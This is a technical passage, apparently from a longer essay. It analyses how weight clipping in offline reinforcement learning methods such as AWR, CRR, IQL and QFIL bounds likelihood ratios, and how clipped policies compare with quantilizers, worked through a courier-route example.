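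When advantages have heavy tails, the average exponential weight Z is infinite at every temperature, so the weighted target does not exist. In a finite dataset, Z is finite, but a few records with the highest returns can outweigh all the others. With light tails the target exists, but its likelihood ratio to μ is still unbounded. For normally distributed advantages, the target's KL divergence from μ is exactly σ²/(2β²), which is only 0.5 at β = σ, yet the largest ratio is infinite.

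Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order k:

D_k = (1/(k − 1)) · log Σ μ(a|s) (π(a|s)/μ(a|s))^k.

As k approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_k becomes the KL divergence. As k goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so capping D_∞ limits the ratio. Intermediate orders also react strongly to rare actions. For the action that went from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.15, D₂ is 11.5 and D_∞ is 16.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite under a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher orders reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept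 the trained reward closer to a more trusted one than KL regularisation did.

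## How a clip on the weights limits the likelihood ratio

Clipping the weights at c limits the likelihood ratio to c/Z(s), because no weight can exceed c however large the advantage. This limit can be well below or well above c. The temperature alone sets no limit when advantages are unbounded.

### Three operations called clipping

Researchers use "clipping" for three different operations. AWR, CRR and IQL clip the weights of training records, which changes the policy that minimizes the loss.

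*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would do from records of another. The standard method multiplies each recorded return by the likelihood ratio π/μ and takes the average. It is called inverse propensity weighting because the probability μ(a|s) is known as the propensity. Suppose the courier firm wants to evaluate a program that always crosses the rail yard. Each yard record has a ratio of 100 and every other record has a ratio of zero, so the estimate is 0.01 × 100 × 16 = 16. This is right on average but very noisy, because it depends on one record in a hundred. Statisticians therefore often cap the ratio. A cap of 20 lowers the estimate to 3.2, even though the program still crosses the yard every time. *Double Clipping* (2023) proves that the resulting bias comes entirely from the ratios above the cap.

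Even when a policy is learned from the clipped estimates, the cap does not limit its likelihood ratio. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, choose the threshold that minimises the error of the value estimate, and use a model of the reward where the inverse propensity exceeds it. Their policies assign one treatment to each type of person, so the likelihood ratio for that treatment is one divided by its propensity. If doctors gave a treatment to one in a thousand patients of some type, a policy that always prescribes it to that type has a ratio of 1,000 at any threshold.

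The choice of threshold may hardly matter in evaluation. In simulations of advertising systems, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that thresholds of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another. That finding does not apply to weighted imitation, where the threshold changes the policy itself.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does clip a policy's likelihood ratio, but relative to the policy at the start of the current update. Once an action's ratio has moved outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that its advantage favours, its record stops contributing to the update. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO does not strictly keep ratios within this range. The clip removes the incentive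 to move a ratio further, but updates for other records change the same network and can still push the ratio outside the range. The paper cites ratios above 4 in practice. Even a strict limit would apply to only one update, because PPO measures the next update's ratios relative to the new policy.

### From weights to probabilities

With clipped weights, the weighted target is

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · min(w, c) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ μ(b|s) · min(w(b), c).

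Dividing by μ(a|s) gives the likelihood ratio, min(w, c)/Z(s). Since the numerator is at most c, the ratio is at most c/Z(s). Any action with w ≥ c has a ratio of exactly c/Z(s).

At the courier's junction with β = 1 and c = 20, the clip reduces the yard's weight from 403 to 20. The normaliser falls from 5.19 to

0.75 × 0.67 + 0.24 × 2.72 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.36,

so the limit is 20/1.36 = 14.8. The weighted target crosses the yard in 14.8% of cases instead of 77.7%. This lowers the accident rate from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,800.

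The inverse of the limit is the *effective q*:

q = Z(s)/c = Σ μ(a|s) · min(w/c, 1).

At the junction it is 6.8%. The name comes from the quantilizer, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1/q, but a clipped policy with the same limit is not necessarily a quantilizer.

Effective q is also the acceptance rate of a sampler that draws an action from μ, accepts it with probability min(w/c, 1), and draws again if it rejects the action. The probability of drawing and accepting action a in one attempt is μ(a|s) · min(w/c, 1). These probabilities sum to q over all actions, and dividing each by q gives the weighted target. The sampler therefore samples exactly from the target, and it needs 1/q draws on average per accepted action, or 14.8 at the junction.

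This also explains why the limit is 1/q. Each attempt produces an accepted action a with probability at most μ(a|s), and a fraction q of attempts succeed, so at most μ(a|s)/q of the accepted actions are a. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same acceptance rule to choose among responses from a language model. Its version stops after a set number of rejections and returns one more draw from the model, unfiltered. This fallback cannot push the ratio above the limit, because an unfiltered draw has a ratio of 1.

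Even if a designer caps the ratio instead of the weight, dividing by Z(s) can push the ratio back above the cap. Without a clip, the yard's ratio at β = 1 is 77.7. Capping it at 20 leaves probabilities that add up to 0.42, and dividing by 0.42 to make them add up to 1 raises the yard's ratio from 20 to 47.

A proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids this by giving the missing probability to the actions below the cap. Each receives a share proportional to μ(a|s) times how far its ratio is below the cap. At the junction, the resulting probabilities are 54% for the main road, 26% for the back street and 20% for the yard, whose ratio is exactly 20.

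### Why a clip of 20 can allow a ratio of 80

It is tempting to read a clip of 20 as a promise that no action becomes more than 20 times as likely. A state with two actions shows otherwise, using the settings of Peng and colleagues for AWR, β = 0.05 and c = 20. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a rare action 1% of the time, and its return is 15 points higher than that of the common action. The average return is then 0.15 above the common action's. This gives the common action an advantage of −0.15 and a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05. The rare action has an advantage of 14.85, and the clip reduces its enormous weight to 20. The normaliser is

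Z = 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25,

so the rare action's ratio is about 80. The learned policy would take it 80% of the time. Without a clip, it would take it practically always, so the clip has only lowered the ratio from 100 to 80.

The likelihood ratio depends on the rare action's weight relative to the common action's. The clip caps the rare action's weight at 20, but the common action's weight can still fall towards zero.

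A more general limit follows from the share p of the behaviour policy's choices whose weights reach the threshold. These choices alone contribute pc to the normaliser, so Z ≥ pc and

c/Z ≤ 1/p.

In the two-action state, p is 1%, so the 1/p limit is 100. The limit is also 100 at the junction with β = 1, where only the yard's weight reaches the threshold, but the actual ratio there is 14.8 because the other two routes contribute most of Z. The limit is nearly exact when the weights below the threshold are close to zero.

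Setting a minimum weight tightens the result. If no weight can fall below a floor f, then Z ≥ pc + (1 − p)f, and

c/Z ≤ c / (pc + (1 − p)f) ≤ c/f.

The last expression does not depend on p, so the bound holds for any behaviour policy and any advantages. In the two-action state, a floor of 0.5 lowers the ratio from 80 to 29, and a floor of 1 lowers it to 17. With a floor of 1, a clip of 20 does guarantee a ratio of at most 20.

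However, the floor also makes the policy keep imitating bad actions. With a floor of 1, a disastrous action gets the same weight as an average one. A lower floor reduces this imitation but allows a higher likelihood ratio.

Sometimes the data set a lower bound on the weights. The couriers' worst route is only 0.4 points below average, so at β = 1 every weight at the junction is at least 0.67. With the clip at 20, this bound is enough to limit the ratio to 20/0.67 ≈ 30.

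### Why a lower temperature can tighten the limit

For standardised advantages that follow a normal distribution under μ, the normaliser is

Z = exp(1/(2β²)) · Φ(β ln c − 1/β) + c · (1 − Φ(β ln c)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term comes from the weights below the threshold and the second from those the clip has reduced to c. The table shows the result for several temperatures. Its middle columns refer to c = 20, and the last gives the limit for c = 100, the threshold in IQL.

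| β | Clip starts at (standard deviations) | Share of choices at the clip | Z | Limit, c = 20 | Limit, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | One in a billion | 1.13 | 17.7 | 88 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.14% | 1.64 | 12.2 | 61 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 3.62 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 5.22 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 44% | 9.21 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The limits in these rows are finite only because the weights are clipped, and they fall as the temperature falls. This is surprising, because a lower temperature normally makes a policy put more probability on high-advantage actions.

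A lower temperature brings more actions up to the threshold c, where they all have the same weight, however much their advantages differ. As β approaches zero, the weight becomes c for every action with a positive advantage and zero for every action with a negative one. The target then imitates the better-than-average half of the behaviour policy, so no ratio exceeds 2. The value of c also has little effect at these temperatures, which is why c = 20 and c = 100 give almost the same limit in the last row.

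The junction follows the same pattern. Lowering β from 1 to 0.05 reduces the yard's ratio from 14.8 to 4, whereas without a clip it would rise from 77.7 to 100. At β = 0.05 the back street's weight is also clipped to 20, so it has the same weight as the yard, even though its advantage is +1 and the yard's is +6. The target therefore takes the back street 96% of the time and the yard 4%.

Effective q, the sampler's acceptance rate, rises from 6.8% to 25%. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a sampler without a clip, which divides each exponential weight by an upper bound on all the weights to get the acceptance probability. The exponent of that bound is inversely proportional to the temperature, so sampling becomes infeasible at low temperatures.

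A lower temperature β tightens the limit when a good share of the recorded behaviour is better than the baseline, but it can raise the limit when very little is. In the two-action state, only one choice in a hundred is better than the baseline, and lowering β from 1 to 0.05 raises the limit from 19 to 80. The rare action's weight stays at the threshold, while the common action's weight falls from 0.86 to 0.05.

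The limit can also be far above the actual ratios. At very high temperatures, all weights approach 1 and the policy approaches plain imitation, so the ratios approach 1 while the limit c/Z approaches c. At the junction, the yard's ratio peaks at 16.5 near β = 2, where its weight just reaches 20, and falls at higher and lower temperatures.

### A higher baseline loosens the limit

When weights are clipped, the baseline matters because it determines which weights reach the threshold. Raising the baseline by δ divides every raw weight by exp(δ/β), which has the same effect on the target as keeping the baseline fixed and multiplying the threshold by exp(δ/β). A higher threshold lowers the effective q and so raises the limit.

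IQL raises the baseline deliberately, since Kostrikov and colleagues use an expectile above the mean. The junction shows the effect, with β = 1 and c = 20 in every row:

| Baseline | Value | Z | Yard's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1.36 | 14.8 |
| 0.9-expectile | 10.8 | 0.72 | 27.8 |
| 0.99-expectile | 13.0 | 0.26 | 77.1 |

In the last row the clip has almost no effect, because the yard's raw weight is only 20.7. Replacing the mean with the 0.9-expectile has just as strong an effect when advantages are normally distributed. At β = 1/3 and c = 20, it raises the limit from 3.8 to 13.4.

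CRR's baseline follows the current policy, so it rises as the policy improves. Suppose the critic's values at the junction never change and the policy reaches each new target before CRR recomputes the baseline. With CRR's published settings, β = 1 and c = 20, the yard's ratio starts at 14.8. The new policy is better than the couriers, so the baseline rises from 10 to 11.2 and the ratio becomes 37. The ratio then rises to 67 and finally to 77.7, the value without any clip. By that point the baseline is 14.1 and the yard's raw weight is 6.4, which is below the threshold of 20, so the clip no longer reduces it. A limit calculated at the start of training would therefore be wrong by the end, even though the recorded behaviour, the critic and the threshold have not changed.

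An accidental error in the baseline has the same effect. At β = 0.05, a baseline network that overestimates by 0.1 is equivalent to raising the threshold by a factor of 7.4. If the network underestimates, the ratio limit tightens, but more actions reach the threshold, so the weights distinguish less well between good and excellent actions.

### The limit holds even when the advantages are wrong

The derivation of c/Z doesn't use the true returns. It uses only the facts that no weight exceeds c and that Z is the average of the same clipped weights that the loss uses. If a critic overrated the yard by a thousand points and the baseline stayed at 10, the yard's ratio would still be 14.8, because its weight is already at the threshold.

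The clip also limits the effect of lucky returns in AWR, where the same action can have a different weight in each record. The action's weight in the target is then the average of its clipped weights, which is also at most c. With c = 20, an exceptionally lucky trip counts at most 20 times as much as an average one.

Errors can still change the limit by changing Z. If the critic underrates the main road and the back street by two points each while the baseline stays at 10, Z falls from 1.36 to 0.36 and the yard's ratio rises to 56. But the weights already include these errors, so the developer can calculate the new limit without knowing the true returns.

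The limit does not determine which actions should have a high ratio. If the yard's advantage of +6 is entirely an error, the target still makes the yard 14.8 times as likely as the couriers did, and under the cost inequality any harm from crossing can grow by the same factor.

### Weights that are bounded from the start

Clipping an exponential is one way to bound the weights, and IQL's expectile provides another. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that IQL's state value V(s) is the average critic value under a policy proportional to μ(a|s) times a weight. The weight is τ for actions with a critic value above V(s) and 1 − τ for actions with a critic value below it.

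If a share p of the behaviour policy's choices have values above V(s), the normaliser is τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p). For τ above one half, the normaliser is at least 1 − τ, so the ratio limit is at most τ/(1 − τ). This bound is about 2.3 for τ = 0.7 and 9 for τ = 0.9, the two values in IQL's experiments. It depends only on τ, so the developer knows it before seeing any data, whatever the scale of the rewards.

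With τ = 0.9, the expectile at the junction is 10.8. The back street and the yard lie above it, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3, while the main road has a ratio of one third. The resulting policy takes the main road 25% of the time, the back street 72% and the yard 3%, and its average return is exactly 10.8.

IQL acts with its exponentially weighted policy instead. With the ant-maze settings, β = 0.1 and c = 100, the target would cross the yard 36% of the time. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues point out this mismatch and propose sampling from the two-level policy by drawing actions from a model of μ and choosing among them according to their weights. In practice they got better results by taking the sampled action with the highest critic value. This is best-of-N sampling, which limits the likelihood ratio relative to the model to N, the number of samples.

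When the baseline is a quantile, such as the 90th percentile, instead of an expectile, an action's weight is inversely proportional to the distance between its value and the baseline. The weight therefore grows without limit as the value approaches the baseline.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear weights to train a robot to fold towels by imitating 972 recorded episodes. A learned model estimates how much progress the robot made during each short sequence of actions. The weight is 0 for progress at least two standard deviations below the mean, 1 for progress at least two above it, and rises linearly in between. If the progress estimates are symmetric around their mean, the average weight is 1/2 and the largest possible likelihood ratio is 2. Whatever the distribution of the estimates, the average weight is at least 0.47, so the ratio stays below 2.13.

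These are the targets each kind of weight would give at the junction. The last row assumes that the mean and standard deviation come from the junction alone.

| Weights | Main road | Back street | Yard | Yard's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1, no clip | 9.7% | 12.6% | 77.7% | 77.7 |
| Exponential, β = 1, c = 20 | 37% | 48% | 14.8% | 14.8 |
| Exponential, β = 0.05, c = 20 | Under 0.01% | 96% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
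| Two-level, τ = 0.9 | 25% | 72% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| Linear between 0 and 1, as in ARM | 59% | 39% | 2.1% | 2.1 |

Mao and colleagues report a 99.4% success rate at folding towels, so a low limit need not prevent good performance. But that result also depends on the progress model and on recordings of the robot recovering from errors, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

ARM's limit of about 2 describes how much a record's influence can grow within the whole training batch, and the ratio for an action within a single state can exceed it. Mao and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of progress over the batch, which mixes many states. Suppose that in one difficult state, most recorded actions make progress 1.5 standard deviations below the batch mean, which gives them a weight of 0.125. A very rare action in that state with exceptional progress has a weight of 1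 and therefore a ratio of almost 8. Calculating a limit on the robot's choices in that state would require the average weight there.

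## Whether the clipped policy is a quantilizer

A clipped policy and a quantilizer can have the same limit on likelihood ratios but choose quite different actions. Besides the limit, a quantilizer has four properties that clipped weighting generally lacks.

| Property of a q-quantilizer | Does the clipped weighted target have it? |
|---|---|
| The likelihood ratio has a finite limit | Yes, the limit is c/Z(s) |
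| The designer chooses q in advance | No, Z(s)/c depends on the advantages, the baseline and β |
| q is the same in every state | No, Z(s) varies between states |
| All the probability goes to the top fraction q | No, every recorded action keeps some |
| No other policy with the same limit has a higher expected utility | No, apart from special cases |

The designer of a quantilizer chooses the limit 1/q directly. With clipped weights, the designer chooses c and β, and the effective q, Z(s)/c, then depends on the advantages in each state. AWR's published settings of β = 0.05 and c = 20 give a limit of 4 at the courier's junction, but 80 in the state where one rare action beats the common one by 15 points. To reduce the limit in that state to 5, the designer would have to lower c there to 0.26.

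The last two properties are related. If a policy gives some probability to a poor action while a better one is below the ratio limit, moving a little probability to the better action raises expected utility without breaking the limit. Such improvements are possible until every action above some cutoff is at the limit and every action below it has zero probability, which is the definition of a quantilizer. The clipped policy can be improved this way because its weights rise gradually up to the threshold.

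The clipped policy is a quantilizer in some special cases. With only two actions, a quantilizer gives the better action probability μ/q and the other action the rest, and any policy that favours the better action has this form for some q. The clipped target in the rare-action state above is therefore a quantilizer with q = 1/80. If the threshold is so low that every weight reaches it, the target is plain imitation, which is a quantilizer with q = 1. A temperature close to zero also produces a quantilizer, but the designer doesn't choose its q.

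### Five actions under one limit

The difference shows up in a state with more actions. The table lists five actions, from worst to best, with their weights before clipping. At β = 1, these weights correspond to advantages of −1.39, −0.69, 0.69, 2.08 and 3.69. The advantages average −0.38 under μ, so the baseline is somewhat above the mean action value, as it would be in IQL.

| Action | μ | Weight | Clip at 20 | Clip at 6.5 | 0.2-quantilizer |
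|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.25 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 8.9% | 11.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 23.7% | 30.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 8% | 8 | 37.9% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 2% | 40 | 23.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest ratio | 1 | – | 11.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected advantage | −0.38 | – | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.55 |
| KL divergence from μ | 0 | – | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.26 |

Clipping at 20 affects only the fifth action. The normaliser Z is then 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.64 + 0.4 = 1.69, and the limit on the likelihood ratio is 20/1.69 = 11.8. For a limit of 5, the threshold c must satisfy c = 5 · Z. A threshold between 2 and 8 clips the fourth and fifth actions, so Z = 0.65 + 0.1c, which gives c = 6.5.

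The clipped policy then gives the two best actions the same probabilities as the 0.2-quantilizer does. The quantilizer gives all of the other half of the probability to the third action, while the clipped policy leaves 19% with the two worst. The clipped policy's expected advantage is therefore 0.32 lower.

A 0.3-quantilizer would do slightly better than this clipped policy, with an expected advantage of 1.26, and its ratio limit is only 3.3. The clip at 20 compares even less well, because a quantilizer could match its expected advantage of 1.68 with a ratio limit of 5.8 instead of 11.8.

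The clipped policy is a random mixture of quantilizers rather than a single quantilizer. Any policy whose likelihood ratio never falls as utility rises is equivalent to drawing q at random and then acting as a q-quantilizer. For the clip at 6.5, the probabilities are 19.2% for plain imitation (q = 1), 11.5% for q = 0.6, and 34.6% each for q = 0.3 and q = 0.1. So about a third of the time the policy acts as a quantilizer with a limit of 10, twice the overall limit, and it compensates by imitating the recorded behaviour more closely the rest of the time.

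### The problem that clipping solves

Exponential weighting charges a price of β for each unit of KL divergence from μ. A quantilizer charges nothing, but forbids ratios above 1/q. A designer can impose both, by choosing the policy in each state that maximises

Σ π(a|s) A(s,a) − β · KL(π‖μ), subject to π(a|s) ≤ μ(a|s)/q for every action.

To solve this, write r for an action's likelihood ratio. The objective is then the average under μ of rA − βr ln r, and the ratios must themselves average 1 under μ, because probabilities add up to one. Attaching a multiplier κ to that condition separates the actions, so that for each one we maximise

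rA − βr ln r − κr, with r between 0 and 1/q.

The derivative, A − β ln r − β − κ, is zero at r = exp((A − λ)/β), where λ = κ + β. The expression is concave in r, so if this value is above 1/q, the best allowed ratio is 1/q itself. The solution is

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · min(exp((A(s,a) − λ)/β), 1/q).

λ must make the probabilities add up to one. Raising λ lowers their sum, so a computer can find the right value by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the five-action state with β = 1 and q = 0.2, λ is 0.26, and the resulting policy is the same as the one with the clip at 6.5.

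The two policies match because clipped weighting solves the same problem. Dividing the clipped weights by Z(s) gives min(exp(A/β)/Z(s), c/Z(s)), which is the formula above with λ = β ln Z(s) and 1/q = c/Z(s). Every clipped target is therefore the best policy in its state for some combination of KL penalty and ratio cap. With a fixed c, the cap varies from state to state, so keeping it constant requires a threshold that varies with the state, c = Z(s)/q.

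With q held at 0.2, the temperature moves the five-action policy between imitation and quantilization:

| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 | Expected advantage | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 30.8% | 40% | 10% | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 44.4% | 40% | 10% | 1.46 | 1.03 |
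| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.55 | 1.26 |

As β falls to zero, the KL penalty disappears and only the cap remains, so the policy becomes the 0.2-quantilizer. Actions with equal advantages always get equal ratios, so this quantilizer shares leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to μ. If the cap is loose enough, the KL penalty alone determines the policy. At β = 1, the largest ratio without a clip is 40/2.09 = 19.1, so any q below 0.052 gives ordinary exponential weighting.

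The same problem arises in distributionally robust optimization. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) trains models to do well even if an adversary changes how much each training example counts. The adversary maximizes the average loss but can't multiply any example's probability by more than 1/α, so its best response is to put all the weight on the worst fraction α of the examples. This is a quantilizer with loss in place of utility, and statisticians call the resulting average loss the conditional value at risk. To make the objective smoother, the paper also penalizes the adversary for KL divergence, which gives the capped problem above. The paper's code solves it by bisection.

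They also bound the loss from smoothing. If no ratio exceeds 1/q, the KL divergence, which is the average of ln r under the new policy, can't exceed ln(1/q). In the notation used here, the capped policy's penalised objective is therefore at most β ln(1/q) below the quantilizer's expected advantage, and its expected advantage is no further below. For β = 1 and q = 0.2, the bound is 1.61, while the actual loss of advantage is 0.32. Because the bound is proportional to β, a developer can get nearly all of the quantilizer's performance by fixing q and lowering β.

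### Fixing the clip instead: CRR's binary filter

If the temperature instead approaches zero with c fixed, in the limit only the actions with a positive advantage keep any weight, and they all have weight c. If they make up a share p of the behaviour policy's choices in a state, the normaliser is pc, and each of them has probability μ/p, which doesn't depend on c.

This policy is a quantilizer with q = p. In the five-action state p is 30%, so the last three actions get 66.7%, 26.7% and 6.7%, each with a ratio of 3.3. The policy is also the target of CRR's binary variant. Wang and colleagues show this by deriving its formula for a policy stored in a table. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) point out that implementations of exponential weighting have to clip the weights, and that lowering the temperature then just turns them into a hard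 threshold.

The binary filter puts all its probability on the top fraction of choices, and no policy with the same ratio limit has a higher expected advantage. But that fraction isn't set in advance, because it depends on how many choices are above average. If one choice in a hundred is excellent and the others are equally mediocre, only the excellent one is above average, and its ratio is 100. If one is disastrous and the others are equally good, those 99 are above average, and their ratio is about 1.01.

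The fraction also changes during training, because CRR's baseline follows the current policy. At the courier's junction, the first round of filtering keeps the back street and the yard, each with a ratio of 4, which raises the average return from 10 to 11.2. If the critic's values stay the same, only the yard is above this new average, so the next round sends the program across the yard every time, with a ratio of 100. Clipped exponential weighting also moved toward the yard, but it took several rounds and ended at a ratio of 77.7.

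In practice CRR's cutoff is less sharp, because Wang and colleagues estimate the baseline from four actions sampled from the policy. An action just below average therefore sometimes passes. Their stricter variant, binary max, copies a recorded action only if the critic rates it above all four samples. While the policy is still a copy of μ, an action that beats a fraction t of μ's choices passes with probability t⁴. These probabilities average 1/5, so the ratio limit is 5, and the target is the same as best-of-5 sampling. As the policy improves, its samples get harder to beat and fewer recorded actions pass.

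### What the filters did in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the clipped exponential variant against both filters. The table shows average returns for some of their simulated tasks.

| Task | Plain imitation | Exponential, clipped | Binary | Binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Cheetah run | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
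| Humanoid run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent two-tap | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The filters did better than exponential weighting on several simple tasks, where Wang and colleagues think exponential weighting made the policy copy too many mediocre actions. Exponential weighting did better on the humanoid tasks, and on humanoid run binary max scored well below plain imitation. There, the binary filter kept only 10–12% of the recorded actions on average and binary max kept 2–5%, which Wang and colleagues speculate was too little data to learn from. On their robotic-arm tasks, the binary filter and the exponential variant performed about equally well.

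If the filters kept those shares in every state, the limits on the likelihood ratio would be about 8 to 10 for the binary filter and 20 to 50 for binary max. The share surely varies, so some states would have much higher limits. The returns are weak evidence of how well a policy does under a given ratio limit, because every score also reflects CRR's reweighting of sampled actions with the critic at evaluation.

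Brandfonbrener and colleagues designed QFIL, a filter that keeps a fixed fraction q of the behaviour policy's actions. QFIL first trains a model of the behaviour policy and a critic. For each recorded state, it draws 100 actions from the model, scores them with the critic and sets the cutoff at the quantile τ = 1 − q, so that a fraction q of them score higher. It then imitates only the recorded actions that score above the cutoff. If the model and the cutoffs are accurate, the target policy is μ/q above the cutoff and zero below it, which makes it a quantilizer with the same q in every state, whatever the scale of the rewards.

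When there are few distinct actions, a filter can exceed the intended limit on the ratio. A quantilizer can give the action at the cutoff part of its full share, but a filter has to keep or drop the whole action. With q = 0.2 in the five-action state, the limit is 5 and the third action is at the cutoff. Keeping it retains 30% of the choices, for a ratio of 3.3, whereas dropping it retains only 10% and raises the ratio to 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that exactly the right share lies above the cutoff. A developer can make the limit hold by keeping actions at the cutoff.

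"Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning" compares its method, QFIL, with exponential weighting clipped at 100, taking the best of four settings for each method and averaging three training runs. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, with a critic that evaluated the behaviour policy, QFIL scored higher on nine, mostly by small margins. The gaps were larger in ant mazes when the critic evaluated the improving policy. QFIL scored 60.0 and 61.3 on the two medium mazes, where exponential weighting scored 0.3 and 0.0. IQL, which also uses exponential weights, scored about 71 on both and did much better than QFIL on the large mazes, so exponential weights alone can't explain the failures in the medium mazes.

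These results show that hard filtering can compete with exponential weighting, but they don't test the limit on likelihood ratios, because the program always took the policy's most probable action at evaluation. In a continuous task, a policy that acts this way has no finite limit on its likelihood ratio.

### Fixing a return threshold

Clipping a weight at c is the same as capping the advantage at β ln c before taking the exponential:

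min(exp(A/β), c) = exp(min(A, β ln c)/β).

With c fixed, this cap moves towards zero as the temperature falls, which is why the binary filter's cutoff is at zero. To put the cutoff at another advantage b, a designer can set the clip threshold to exp(b/β) as β falls. The policy then approaches imitation of the actions whose advantage is at least b.

Benjamin Kolb suggests a smooth version of this in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal on limiting how hard reinforcement learning optimises a faulty reward. He weights a whole sequence of actions by σ((R − b)/α), where R is its return, b is a return threshold, α acts as the temperature, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The weight is nearly exponential in R far below the threshold and nearly constant far above it. As α goes to zero, the weight becomes a hard cutoff and the policy becomes a quantilizer. As b goes to infinity,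 the method becomes ordinary exponential weighting. The weight always lies between half of min(exp((R − b)/α), 1) and that minimum itself, so Kolb's method is close to clipped weighting with a rounded corner.

If the cutoff b is set in units of return, q still depends on the data. In the five-action state, b = 2 keeps the last two actions and gives a q of 10%, while b = 3 keeps only the last and gives a q of 2% and a ratio of 50. If no action in a state reaches b, a clipped policy near zero temperature puts all its probability on the best action available, so a cutoff that is modest in one state can make the policy a maximiser in another.

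### Which policy has the best worst case

Among policies with the same limit on likelihood ratios, a quantilizer has the highest expected advantage. But the limit exists because the advantage may leave something out. Carey compares policies by their guaranteed performance, which is the stated reward plus the worst hidden part of the reward consistent with an average hidden loss of at most k in the demonstrations. The policy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be for a single action.

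Suppose first that it has an upper bound h. For a policy whose largest likelihood ratio is ρ, the guarantee is

expected stated reward − kρ − (ρ − 1)h.

In the worst case, the action with the largest ratio has the hidden loss and all the others have a hidden benefit of h. The only properties of the policy that affect the guarantee are its largest ratio, ρ, and its expected stated reward. Since the quantilizer has the highest expected stated reward of any policy with the same ρ, Carey concludes, following Taylor, that none of those policies has a better guarantee. A clipped policy with the same ρ has the same worst-case hidden loss, so its guarantee is lower than the quantilizer's by the difference in their expected stated rewards.

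When the hidden part has a lower bound −h but no upper bound, the ranking changes. Always taking the action with the highest stated reward, which Carey calls optimisation, guarantees that reward minus h. Imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average stated reward minus k. Carey's proof supports the claim that no policy can beat the larger of these two guarantees, so quantilizing never gives a better guarantee than both. Carey states the theorem more strongly, claiming that no policy can beat either guarantee, but this can't be right when the two differ, because the policy with the larger guarantee beats the smaller one.

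The proof splits a policy into a scaled-down copy of μ and a remainder. The size of the copy is the policy's *smallest* likelihood ratio, because an adversary can assign large benefits to the action with that ratio and losses of h to all the others. A quantilizer that has dropped an action has a smallest ratio of zero, so it can lose the full h. The clipped policy keeps every action, and its smallest ratio in the five-action state is 0.19.

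The table applies these results to the five-action state, with the advantages as the stated reward and k = 0.1. The quantilizer and the clipped policy both have a limit of 5. The last row shows the case with no bound in either direction, where only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

| Hidden part of an action | Optimisation | Imitation | 0.2-quantilizer | Clipped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
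| Never below −2 | 1.69 | −0.48 | −0.45 | −0.41 |
| Never below −6 | −2.31 | −0.48 | −4.45 | −3.64 |
| No bounds | None | −0.48 | None | None |

When the hidden part can only be a loss, the quantilizer's guarantee is 0.32 higher than the clipped policy's, the same as the gap in expected advantage. When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the clipped policy has the better guarantee once that limit exceeds about 1.8. This only weakly favours the clipped policy, because either optimisation or imitation does better than both.

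The first row is the usual setting for a ratio limit. Even there, the best q depends on how much hidden loss the demonstrations contain. For k = 0.1 the best choice is q = 0.1, with a guarantee of 1.40. For k = 0.02 it is q = 0.02, which means always taking the fifth action, and for k = 0.2 it is q = 0.3. A fixed clip can't adjust its effective q to k, because that q depends on the stated advantages, which contain no information about hidden losses.

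### The case for the softer policy

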